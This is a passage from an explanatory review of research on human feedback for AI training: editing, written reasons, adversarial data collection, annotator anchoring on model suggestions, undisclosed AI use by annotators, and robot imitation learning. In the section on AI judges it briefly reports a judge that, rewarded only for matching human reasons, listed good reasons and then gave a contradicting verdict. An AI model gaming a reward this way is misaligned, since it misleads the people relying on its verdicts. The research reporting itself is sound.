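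As the theory predicts, demonstrations worked much better for summaries when the user edited thoroughly. Preference pairs gave more erratic results. For summaries edited by a thorough user, they made the model worse than no training, perhaps partly because models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Using the same edits in both ways gave the clearest benefit. It cut the editing of summaries by more than half compared with either method alone, but didn't help with emails. The researchers did not run the cost-based method because it was too hard to implement.

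No person made any of these edits, which is a serious limitation, and the hidden preferences were short written lists. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pick up unstated preferences that somebody could have written down, but not whether it could pick up a doctor's sense of when a reply is too blunt. Other researchers have collected edits from professional writers, which is closer to that case.

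### Explaining a choice

Annotators can also write a sentence or two about why they preferred one response. Researchers have mostly used these reasons to train AI judges, which are language models that compare two responses, write out their reasoning and give a verdict. Developers use these judges as reward models. Training usually rewards the judge whenever its verdict matches the annotator's, regardless of the reasoning it wrote.

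A judge choosing between two options can often be right for the wrong reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. Annotators preferred the second response, partly because the first broke the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini model also chose the second, but it did so because of the heading "Under 100 Characters" and the emojis, without checking the length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even among strong models, 20–30% of correct verdicts come with a flawed critique. This almost never happened with maths problems, where it is hard to reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

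Wang, Liu and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether human reasons help. They took the explanations that annotators had written for HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 break them up into separate points. During training, a judge listed its own reasons, and another model checked how many of the human points it had found. The reward was:

reward = (match with the human reasons) × (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if not)

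For comparison, the researchers trained the same models in the same way but without the reward for matching human reasons. Including that reward raised average accuracy on two sets of test comparisons from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The researchers then used the larger judges as reward models to train language models. The language model trained with the judge that had learned from human reasons scored 69% on a creative writing test, against 62% for the one trained with the comparison judge. When the researchers rewarded only the match with human reasons, the judge learned to list good reasons and then give a verdict that contradicted them.

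Training on verdicts alone also made the judge's reasoning worse. Before training, the judge made about 25% of the points that the human annotators made. This fell to 21% after training on verdicts alone, but rose to 37% after training on both verdicts and human reasons. After training on verdicts alone, 62% of the judge's reasons just praised the winner without comparing it to the loser, up from 18%. On creative writing, an out-of-domain test with different annotators, adding human reasons mostly just kept the judge from getting worse. It matched 25% of the annotators' points, compared with 24% before training and 17% after training on verdicts alone.

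Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used the reasons differently. Two copies of a model judge the same pair, but only one, the teacher, has the annotator's reason in its input. The other copy learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word at each point in the text. This signal is far more detailed than a single reward for a correct verdict.

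On matters of taste and emphasis, such as which chat response is more helpful, judges trained with reasons were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained on labels alone. On maths and code, labels alone were about as good and sometimes better. This makes sense because the standard for a good maths answer is already clear, while a chat response can be good in many ways and a reason identifies which ones mattered.

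However, reasons alone did not improve the larger judge overall, which scored 80.2% with them and 80.3% without. It reached 82.5% only when the researchers ignored the 70% of positions where reading the reason had most increased the teacher's certainty. For instance, when an annotator had called a response "difficult to read", the teacher predicted "Readability" as the next criterion with near certainty. Copying this prediction probably teaches a judge to repeat the annotator's wording. At other positions, the reason made the teacher less certain. One judge had chosen originality as the criterion for a story, and the annotator's reason led the teacher to include correctness and fidelity as well. These positions were more useful to learn from. This is encouraging for tacit judgement because it suggests that a short, incomplete reason can still direct a model towards the right considerations,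 much as a human teacher does by pointing at an example.

Hong and colleagues also trained the smaller judge on detailed lists of criteria that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each comparison. These lists were nearly eight times as long as the annotators' reasons, but the judge scored lower with them (77.7%) than with the reasons (79.0%). Experts' stated criteria have also sometimes lowered a model's accuracy. The effect of using reasons instead of labels is harder to isolate in this study than in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, because Hong and colleagues changed the training method as well as the data.

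### Equal time, equal money

Richer input has to be worth the extra time, because an annotator who spends twice as long on each response gets through half as many. Marking passages took only 9% longer than choosing, but rewriting by hand is slower. When Yang and colleagues timed three annotators on 21 image descriptions, ranking four responses took a median of 336 seconds, and editing one until it was good enough took 681.

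They also tested a quicker kind of correction. The annotator reads until the first wrong word, picks a replacement from the model's own suggestions or types one, and the model continues from there. This took a median of 330 seconds, about the same as ranking. It is faster than editing partly because a model often repeats a mistake and an editor has to find every instance, whereas a model corrected early tends to stay consistent with the correction.

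Ranking produced an acceptable response for only 11 of the 21 prompts, because all four candidates were bad for the other 10. The doctor had the same problem with her missing question. Both kinds of correction produced an acceptable response for every prompt, because the annotators kept correcting until they were satisfied. But Yang and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on the corrections, so we only know that they are easy to collect.

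Detailed feedback isn't always worth the extra effort. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), a study of models that generate images from text, found at least one setting in which fine-grained feedback gave no immediate benefit, and advised developers with a fixed budget to consider which details are worth collecting. Quantity can also make up for a lack of detail. Han and colleagues found that reward models trained on preference pairs were better than ones trained on single yes-or-no ratings, but the difference became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. A company with millions of users can easily collect that many ratings, while a hospital that wants to record one doctor's judgement can't. Detail is therefore probably most valuable when the person giving feedback has little time.

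### Human judgement or more training pairs?

Results from CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking passages does more than produce extra data by turning one response into several training pairs. Their best model learned from 1,303 pairs, but a model trained on a sample of 277 of them scored only 14 points lower, equivalent to losing 52% of the time. The model trained on the sample also beat one trained on the same number of ordinary choices by 155 points.

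The kind of pair seems to matter more. Two responses sampled from a model usually each have some strengths, so the annotator's choice gives little information about any one strength. A rewrite differs from the original mainly where somebody found a fault. But Llama wrote the rewrites, and a model can often improve its own work by trying again. CH-Wang and colleagues did not also have Llama revise its responses without the marks, which would have shown how much the annotators contributed.

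Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) made this comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using complaints from real conversations but no training. They kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and had models revise the faulty responses with and without seeing the complaints. A large model fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it. A model about the size of CH-Wang's Llama fixed 53% with it and 26% without. If marks work similarly, annotators may have been responsible for roughly half of Llama's successful fixes, though this is a guess based on a different task.

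An AI judge produced these figures by checking whether each revision did what the user had asked, which clearly favours a model that was given the request. The judge also agreed poorly with a human checker on the real conversations. Agreement was good in a second experiment, where the researchers planted known errors in good responses. The small model fixed 78% of those errors with feedback and 43% without, but a model wrote the feedback.

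Better revisions don't necessarily make better training data. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests after users had complained about the first answer. It wrote one set when given the complaints and another when given only the original requests. They then fine-tuned two small models on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on the answers written with the complaints scored higher in three of four comparisons. On the longer and harder questions of WildBench, they scored lower in all four, in one case 32 against 52.

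One likely reason is that many complaints are about something the user hadn't mentioned. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan, training on the improved answer teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who just asked for pasta. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes models worse at following clear instructions. The scoring may also be part of the reason, since Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested an AI judge on real conversations where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge picked that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

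A study outside language models gives a further reason for caution. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people compared recordings of how trained agents behaved. Adding human reasons to ordinary preference training raised the agents' score from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. But with regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, the agents scored 68% and 82% without any reasons, and the full method did no better. Choices can therefore look uninformative because of how developers trained on them.

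That objection doesn't apply to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which changed only the reward. Its result is the best evidence that human judgement itself adds something. The details that helped most were short and specific, such as a marked passage with a reason attached or a sentence on what decided the choice. The number of pairs made little difference. It is still unknown how much of the benefit of marking came from the annotators and how much from Llama's second attempt.

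## What happens to the data when people and models produce examples together?

The doctor edits a reply after the model has finished it, but people and models can also work on an example together. Some developers ask people to try to fool the model, so people write about whatever it gets wrong. Others have the model suggest an answer before the person has given one, and people tend to agree with the suggestion. In either case, the data may contain less of the person's own judgement than the developers suppose.

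### The model as an opponent

People who write examples for pay tend to fall into habits. The best-studied case is natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. If the passage says that Jenny loves all animals, it follows that she loves cats, but not that she hates dogs. Someone who has to write a hundred false statements may soon rely on words like "never", and a model trained on them can learn to look for those words without reading the passage.

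Researchers use dynamic adversarial data collection to break such habits. Writers try to fool a model, and researchers keep retraining it on the writers' examples so old tricks stop working. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran the first long test of the method in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Each worker received one of ten passages, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and Michael Faraday's family, and wrote ten statements about it. Workers saw the model's verdict after each statement, and earned a bonus if the verdict was wrong and the statement passed a check by other people.

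To check the statement, at least three other workers labelled it without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more voted, and the researchers kept the statement only if four of the five agreed. After each round, which took about a day, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all the data so far and gave the new version to the next round of writers.

The check stops writers from earning bonuses for wrong or ambiguous statements. But like the filter on the *HelpSteer2* ratings, it can also remove examples that only an expert would label correctly.

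Wallace and colleagues compared three ways of collecting data. One group of writers worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model the researchers kept updating. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds, or 11,000 in total. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on each group's data. They also trained a newer model, ALBERT, to see whether the data was useful for other models.

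| Writers worked with | Statements kept | Average length in words | ALBERT's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 7,684 | 10.1 | 83.1% |
| A fixed model | 7,102 | 10.9 | 84.6% |
| An updated model | 6,911 | 12.1 | 85.8% |

The test consisted of about 1,000 statements on the same ten passages. Three of the researchers wrote two thirds of them and five outside specialists wrote the rest, none of them trying to fool a model. After four rounds, RoBERTa did best when trained on the ordinary data. But the benefit of adding more of it soon levelled off, and by round 20 the model trained on the updated-opponent data made 26% fewer errors. That model's accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the one trained on ordinary data, compared with 93.2% for people.

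The writers seem to have run out of easy ideas and had to find new ones. In the last round, one writer in the ordinary group gave the name of Faraday's mother. A writer facing the updated model fooled it by writing that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, which requires the reader to count relatives. The adversarial statements also had more varied vocabulary and more complex grammar.

The statements written against the updated model also contained somewhat fewer clues to the correct label. A model that saw only the statements, without the passages, labelled 75% of the ordinary ones correctly and 70% of the adversarial ones. However, always guessing the more common label would have been right about 59% of the time for the ordinary statements and 55% for the adversarial ones, so most of the drop comes from a more even balance of labels.

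Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each because they take longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value in the long run, since a few of them improved accuracy more than many ordinary ones. But part of the benefit depends on using the same model as the opponent and the learner. With ALBERT, the updated-opponent data led to only 16% fewer errors than ordinary data.

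None of the three datasets improved the models' performance on other material. On two existing inference datasets, the final models all did about as well as the original model had before this training. The model had learned more about ten passages from twenty rounds of clever statements, but apparently not much about inference in general.

### Writing for the model's weak points

A larger experiment suggests why. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages either in the ordinary way or to fool one of two models, BERT and ELECTRA. Everyone received 75 cents for five questions, and workers trying to fool a model received another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, which could double their pay. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions.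 There was only one round, and the researchers didn't update the models during it.

Training on the adversarial questions usually helped models with other adversarial questions. For instance, RoBERTa scored at least 6 percentage points higher on three such tests after training on questions that fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On twelve out-of-domain tests, which covered material such as news, school textbooks and biomedical research, BERT usually did better after training on ordinary questions. The difference was significant on nine of the tests and more than 10 points on six of those. The main exception was a test of numerical reasoning, whose creators had also collected its questions adversarially.

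Kaushik and colleagues also separated the effect of trying to fool the model from the effect of succeeding. For each passage, they took the questions that had fooled BERT, an equal number chosen at random from all the adversarial writers' questions, and an equal number from the ordinary writers. On the biomedical test, BERT got 23.5% of answers exactly right after training on the questions that had fooled it, 30.3% after training on the random adversarial questions, and 35.1% after training on the ordinary ones. Discarding the failed attempts therefore made the data worse, at least for new material.

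In the BERT comparison, 13% of the ordinary questions started with "when", but only 9% of the random adversarial questions and 4% of the successful ones did. BERT was probably good at finding dates, and writers who noticed this stopped asking about them. Some wrote puzzles about the numbers in the passage, although the instructions told them not to ask about its structure. Readers of an encyclopaedia entry normally want to know when things happened, so the bonus had pushed the writers away from their own sense of what was worth asking.

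The same thing could happen to the doctor. If her bonus depended on getting the model to make mistakes, she might write fifty messages in which a joke hides the serious symptom, and none from a worried man with an ordinary cough. The examples would be hard, and each might contain real expertise, but together they would misrepresent her practice. A model trained on them could learn to treat every joke as a possible sign of serious illness.

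Mixing the two kinds of data is a partial remedy. When Kaushik and colleagues added the adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones, the disadvantage on new material disappeared on several more tests, although adding ordinary questions instead was still often better. They also suggested having writers alter existing questions until the model fails, which would keep the subjects closer to what people normally ask.

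Wallace and colleagues hoped that many rounds would overcome the weakness Kaushik and colleagues found with one round. The extra rounds helped to some extent, since the final model did better on statements that nobody had written to fool a model, but those statements were about passages it had already trained on. Neither experiment found a general benefit on unfamiliar material from writing examples to fool the model.

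### Linguists who steer the writers

An expert can also guide the writers, instead of leaving them to find the model's weaknesses by trial and error. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on natural language inference. Crowd workers were split into three groups of similar ability, and 99 people took part over five weekly rounds. One group just wrote statements. A second received new instructions from linguists after each round, and the third could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

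Between rounds, five linguists trained models on the data, looked for shortcuts the models had learned, and read through the examples. They banned five to seven words that gave away each label and offered small bonuses for optional challenges. For instance, they noticed in the first round that most statements relied only on the passage, so they asked for some that needed background knowledge. One worker, writing about a sentence that mentioned Britain and America, called them countries on opposite sides of the world.

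The linguists succeeded in making the data harder. Models scored about 5 points lower on examples from the two guided groups, and the researchers saw no sign that these examples contained more mistakes. Models were also worse at guessing the label from the statement alone. Models trained on the guided data did somewhat better on a test of one shortcut the linguists had targeted, assuming that a statement follows from a passage if it uses the same words. But training on the guided data gave no measurable advantage on out-of-domain tests.

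The chatroom most resembled an apprenticeship. From the third round on, the linguists posted creative examples from earlier rounds with a brief comment, much as Polanyi's teacher points at instances. Workers in this group followed the challenges more accurately in the last two rounds, but the chatroom had no measurable effect on the dataset and nearly doubled the linguists' workload. Including the linguists' time, each example cost 59% more than in the unguided group, compared with 31% more for instructions alone.

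This experiment is weak evidence against apprenticeship itself. Workers mostly used the chatroom to ask whether a particular trick counted towards a bonus, and fewer of them were active in it by the fourth round. The linguists were also trying to remove faults they could name, so the experiment mainly tested explicit knowledge. Consistent with this, the data improved only in the respects the linguists had identified.

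All three experiments date from 2021 and used models with only a few hundred million parameters. A crowd worker would find it much harder to fool a current model with a sentence about Faraday's relatives, so the effects would probably differ in size today. The incentive would remain, because every model has weak points, and a bonus for finding them gives people a reason to write about little else.

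### The model as an adviser

Developers use models to help annotators more often than to challenge them. The model suggests a label, and the annotator confirms or changes it. This seems like a safe way to save time because a person still makes every decision.

The trouble is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. Suppose an annotator has to label an interview in which a man says he got vaccinated so he could have his grandchildren round again. Without help, she might look through the list of motives and choose "family and friends". If a model has suggested "getting back to normal", she is more likely to check whether that label is wrong. It isn't clearly wrong, so she accepts it. She has made a real judgement, but about whether one label is acceptable, which is easier than deciding which label fits best.

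*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The main part of the experiment used 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Five people annotated each quotation, choosing from 20 labels. One group labelled without suggestions. The other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text that said the suggestions came from AI, or as highlighted options in the form.

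The researchers then checked how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also applied.

| Annotators who had to agree | Share of GPT-4's labels applied, without suggestions | Share applied, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions, so telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the shift. Highlighting the labels in the form produced the most unanimous agreement. With suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B instead of GPT-4, a majority applied 65% of the model's labels.

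Majority voting normally protects a dataset from individual mistakes, but it can make anchoring worse. If each of five annotators independently applies a label with probability q, the probability that at least three of them apply it is:

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

When q rises from 45% to 70%, P rises from about 41% to about 84%. A suggestion that makes each person 25 percentage points more likely to apply a label therefore makes the majority 43 points more likely to apply it, close to what Schroeder and colleagues found. The formula only roughly describes their annotators, since all five agreed more often than it predicts, probably because some labels were obvious and others doubtful. Even so, voting cancels out errors that people make separately, while a suggestion that everyone sees pushes them all the same way.

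Anchoring also makes the model look better than it is. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the labels that apply and adds few that don't. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when judged against annotators who worked alone and 0.79 when judged against annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its labels hadn't changed. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

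A developer who saw only the assisted labels could easily conclude that GPT-4 understood these conversations nearly as well as people do. Inter-annotator agreement, the usual check on quality, would not reveal the problem, because agreement rises when all the annotators see the same suggestion.

The content of the data changed too. Annotators working alone found only 4 quotations in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, the fewest for any personal motive. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which tied this motive for second most common. A health department might plan a different campaign depending on which set of labels it used.

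The suggestions may have been right. A tired annotator with 20 labels to consider can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind her of it. The annotators who worked alone did not agree with each other especially well, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that people can be noisy judges of such material. Their experiment can't show how much of the shift came from annotators correcting mistakes and how much from deferring to the model, because the only labels available for comparison were those of the unassisted crowd. However, the two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with that crowd. This suggests that the models shared an interpretation of the labels that differed from the annotators', and that the suggestions partly replaced the annotators' interpretation with the models'.

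Suggestions from GPT-4 didn't make the annotators faster. Labelling took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though part of the difference may be due to an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt that they understood the task better, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others. They were paying attention, yet their labels were much closer to GPT-4's than they would otherwise have been.

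Crowd workers with no connection to New York's communities may be easier to sway than experts, and Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing this. But experts could also be swayed when their judgement is tacit. A doctor who can say why a suggestion is wrong will probably reject it. If she only senses that something is off, she can't easily argue against a fluent, plausible suggestion, and she may decide that her first impression was wrong. The same risk applies when she edits a model's draft, since the draft is also a suggestion.

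### Annotators who hand the work to AI

An annotator can also ask a chatbot for the answer without telling anyone. The developers then believe they have collected a person's judgement when they have collected the output of another model, or an earlier output of the model they are trying to improve. If the doctor pasted her patients' messages into ChatGPT and submitted the replies as demonstrations, those replies might well begin with a list of possible causes, the habit she was supposed to correct.

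Estimates of how often participants use AI to complete online studies vary widely, mostly because researchers have had to rely on participants' own admissions or on guesses based on writing style. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and did paid studies on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit participants. They then matched the times of the chats to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026 to see when someone had asked ChatGPT for help with a study.

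ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over those three years. But 68% of these people had used it at least once, and a few used it constantly, with 21 of them, or 5%, accounting for 64% of the cases. This concentration is a particular danger for training data, where a small group may write a large share of the examples.

More than half of the affected submissions included AI answers to subjective questions, such as those about the person's own attitudes or preferences, where a substitute is least useful. The researchers who commissioned the studies approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. They approved all 60 submissions in which the instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

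People also seem to under-report the habit. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. An indirect method, in which people reported how many statements on a list were true of them but not which ones, gave 14%. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of these weekly users had used it on a study, as in the group with shared histories, the true figure would be at least 43%. The two groups may differ, though, and some people may have forgotten a single question they asked two years ago.

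The 1% figure may be too low, because most of the 408 people also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. But weekly ChatGPT users probably ask for help more often than the average worker. The figure also averages over studies of every kind, including many that just ask people to click on options and so give them little reason to consult a chatbot.

AI use appears much higher on some other platforms and tasks. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older platform. They couldn't confirm individual cases, but the difference between the platforms is too large for detection errors to explain. They also cite an earlier estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical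 Turk workers used AI for a summarising task. Wallace, Kaushik and Parrish and their colleagues all recruited their writers on Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT existed. Anyone repeating those experiments there today might mostly measure how well one model can write examples that another gets wrong, because workers might use AI to write them.

These figures come from research studies, and commercial annotation may differ. Sehgal and colleagues found that people were more likely to use AI on longer and better-paid studies, and writing training examples for an AI company is often both long and well paid. There is no measured rate for such work, but Cox (2026) provides anecdotal evidence in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media. Contractors who worked on OpenAI's models said that people regularly lost their jobs for using AI, and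 one said that "tons" had been caught among thousands. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, confirmed that it prohibits AI use and removes people for it.

One contractor who admitted using AI told Cox that they felt no joy in the work and needed "a little boost". Another, who had worked for several AI companies, said they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Banning AI wouldn't prevent these choices, which a person made without expressing any judgement of quality.

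### Keeping a person's contribution independent

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have people judge before they see a suggestion. The doctor would write down her own answer, then see the model's, and could change her mind. If the developers keep both answers, they have one that the model could not have influenced and a record of what the suggestion changed. Schroeder and colleagues did not test this order, so their experiment can't show how well it works. But their unassisted group, like someone giving a first answer, worked without seeing suggestions, and its labels were very different from the assisted ones. Judging first takes as long as working alone, but this may not matter much, since the suggestions saved no time in their experiment.

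If judging first is too expensive for a whole dataset, developers can have some annotators label a random sample without suggestions. Comparing their labels with the assisted ones would show how much the suggestions had influenced people. Developers should also use only unassisted labels to test the model that made the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues think that showing several alternatives, or the model's confidence in its answer, might reduce anchoring too, but they haven't tested either.

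When people write examples to beat a model, how independent those examples are of the model depends on how the writers are paid. A bonus for each success steers them toward some subjects and away from others. Some of the lost subjects can be restored by keeping the failed attempts, as Kaushik and colleagues did in their random sample, or by adding examples from people who never saw the model.

Undisclosed AI use is harder to prevent. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had noticed AI-written responses. Most of the 44 had expected this, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions, such as warnings or attention checks. The true number is probably higher, since the more experienced researchers reported AI-written responses more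 often. However, the respondents had chosen to answer a survey on the subject, so they may have been unusually concerned about it. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

Detection is unreliable. The researchers mostly looked for an AI-like style, which is a matter of opinion, or suspiciously fast work. According to Cox, one set of instructions for reviewing OpenAI contractors' work forbids AI detection tools because they make too many mistakes, and has reviewers judge the overall pattern instead. Sehgal and colleagues similarly recommend looking at each worker's record across many studies. Removing the heaviest 5% of users would have cut the share of assisted submissions in their data from 1% to 0.4%.

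When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but so did the quality of the data. On Prolific, they asked one group of 50 people not to use AI and found no suspected cases. The group that received no such request had fewer than five, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Developers also have to decide how much help to allow. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, the most common exception researchers would make was for polishing grammar. This is reasonable when only the facts matter, but it is riskier for tacit judgement, because the doctor may express hers through wording she couldn't explain, such as a blunt short sentence where a chatbot would add a reassuring one. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that even light editing by a language model can change a text's meaning and voice.

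Their respondents had more confidence in making the work worth doing. They recommended short, meaningful tasks with fair pay, and some preferred a small in-house group whose work they could check regularly. If independence is essential, people can work under supervision in a laboratory. These measures cost more per example and produce fewer examples. But a crowd is a poor source of expert judgement anyway, and a hospital that wants to record what one doctor knows can afford to have her work without a chatbot.

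## Can a person's physical skill pass to a robot through demonstration and correction?

A doctor training a language model can type the reply she wants, but someone teaching a robot to fit a belt over a pulley has to supply movements. That person usually can't say how hard they are pulling or how they know when to stop. For more than 30 years, researchers have tried to solve this problem by recording what skilled people do and training machines to copy it. Copying alone is fragile, and the more successful methods add corrections from the person and practice by the robot.

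### Cloning pilots

Early work started from tacit knowledge. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, wrote that people with real-time control skills usually cannot communicate those skills. But a learning program with enough recordings of a trained expert can construct rules that behave similarly. Researchers called the resulting programs clones and the method behavioural cloning, which is the simplest form of imitation learning. They tried it first on balancing a pole, then on flying a simulated aircraft.

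*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the flying experiment, which Sammut and three colleagues first reported in 1992. Three people each flew the same route 30 times in a simulator, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, making two turns and landing. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator saved the new setting with the aircraft's height, speed and angle, producing about 90,000 records. A program then turned each pilot's records into decision trees, which are nested IF–THEN rules, with a separate tree for each control at each stage of the flight.

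One of these rules handled take-off. If the aircraft was moving and its nose was no more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the clone pulled back hard on the stick. Otherwise it held the pitch level. Because the controls took effect after a delay, the nose kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's usual angle. A pilot asked for the rule would probably have said to pull back until the nose reached 11 degrees, and a program that did so would have overshot. The clone used the same kind of rules as an expert system, but they came from pilots' behaviour instead of interviews with them.

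The recordings still didn't show what a pilot had been responding to. People take at least a second to react to a sudden event, but pilots also anticipate where the aircraft will be and prepare for it. The program therefore paired each action with the state of the aircraft a fixed time earlier, which was a guess at what had prompted the action. The researchers also had to clone each pilot separately, because pilots can fly the same route in different ways. One might keep a steady height with the throttle, and another by repeatedly tilting the nose up or down.

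The clones flew very smoothly because simplifying the trees removed many of the pilots' slips and late corrections. However, a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of the recordings.

### How small errors grow

Recordings of a good pilot mostly show the aircraft where it should be. If a model trained to copy the pilot drifts to one side, it sees the runway from an angle the pilot never did, so it has nothing to copy and may drift further. A model that labels recordings of chest sounds doesn't have this problem, because a mistake on one recording doesn't affect the next.

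Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is still in situations the person showed. In the worst case, one wrong action takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later action is wrong too. The chance that this starts at step t is at most ε, and it then spoils the T − t + 1 steps that are left. The expected number of wrong actions is therefore at most:

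ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If ε is 0.01 and T is 100, this comes to about 50 mistakes. The exact figure is about 37, because the clone can make its first mistake only once. For small error rates, doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the number of mistakes.

Ross and colleagues give a bound of εT², which is about twice as high, because errors may not be evenly spread. A clone that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right in the situations the person showed, also has an average error rate of 1%. If the first mistake ruins everything after it, all 100 actions are wrong, which matches the bound of 0.01 × 100² = 100. The bound then guarantees nothing, since no clone can make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps. Their driving experiment used five actions a second, a rate at which 100 steps take only 20 seconds.

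This analysis describes a worst case. Many mistakes are harmless, and a robot arm that reaches slightly too far may still end up in a position the demonstrations covered. But the analysis explains why more demonstrations of the same good performance may not help. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to copy a person's steering in a racing game where the track floats in space. Training on extra laps didn't reduce the number of times the system's car fell off. The person's laps were nearly all alike, so they didn't show how to get back from the edge.

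### Corrections where the robot goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert first demonstrates the task, and the developers train a system on the recordings. The system then attempts the task and gets into its own kinds of trouble. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reached, and the developers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the system and repeat the process. Under certain conditions, the number of mistakes beyond the expert's own is then at most:

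uTε + a constant

Here u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert could always recover within three steps, u would be about 3. With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, the bound would be 3 plus the constant, compared with 100 for plain copying. But if the robot drops a glass, no expert can undo the damage. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

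The comparison also slightly favours DAgger, because ε in the bound for plain copying is the error rate in situations the person showed, while in DAgger's bound it is the error rate in situations the system itself reaches, which are more varied and probably harder to learn. DAgger's guarantee also requires many rounds of correction, and longer tasks need more of them.

With DAgger, the system playing the racing game stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second experiment, with Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program instead of a person. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a system that had only copied it often got stuck with Mario pressed against an obstacle. With DAgger, the system reached those positions during training and learned to get out of them.

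The original DAgger method doesn't suit tacit skill very well, because the expert has to supply actions without being in control. A driver would have to look at a picture and say how far she would turn the wheel, without feeling how the car responds. Robotics researchers therefore often use a variant called human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail.

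### A correction session

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines human takeovers with the robot's own practice. In one task, the robot had to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. Too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it sticking out.

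The operator spends about five minutes moving the robot by remote control to collect roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The researchers use these images to train a detector to recognise when the card is inserted. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts making its own attempts.

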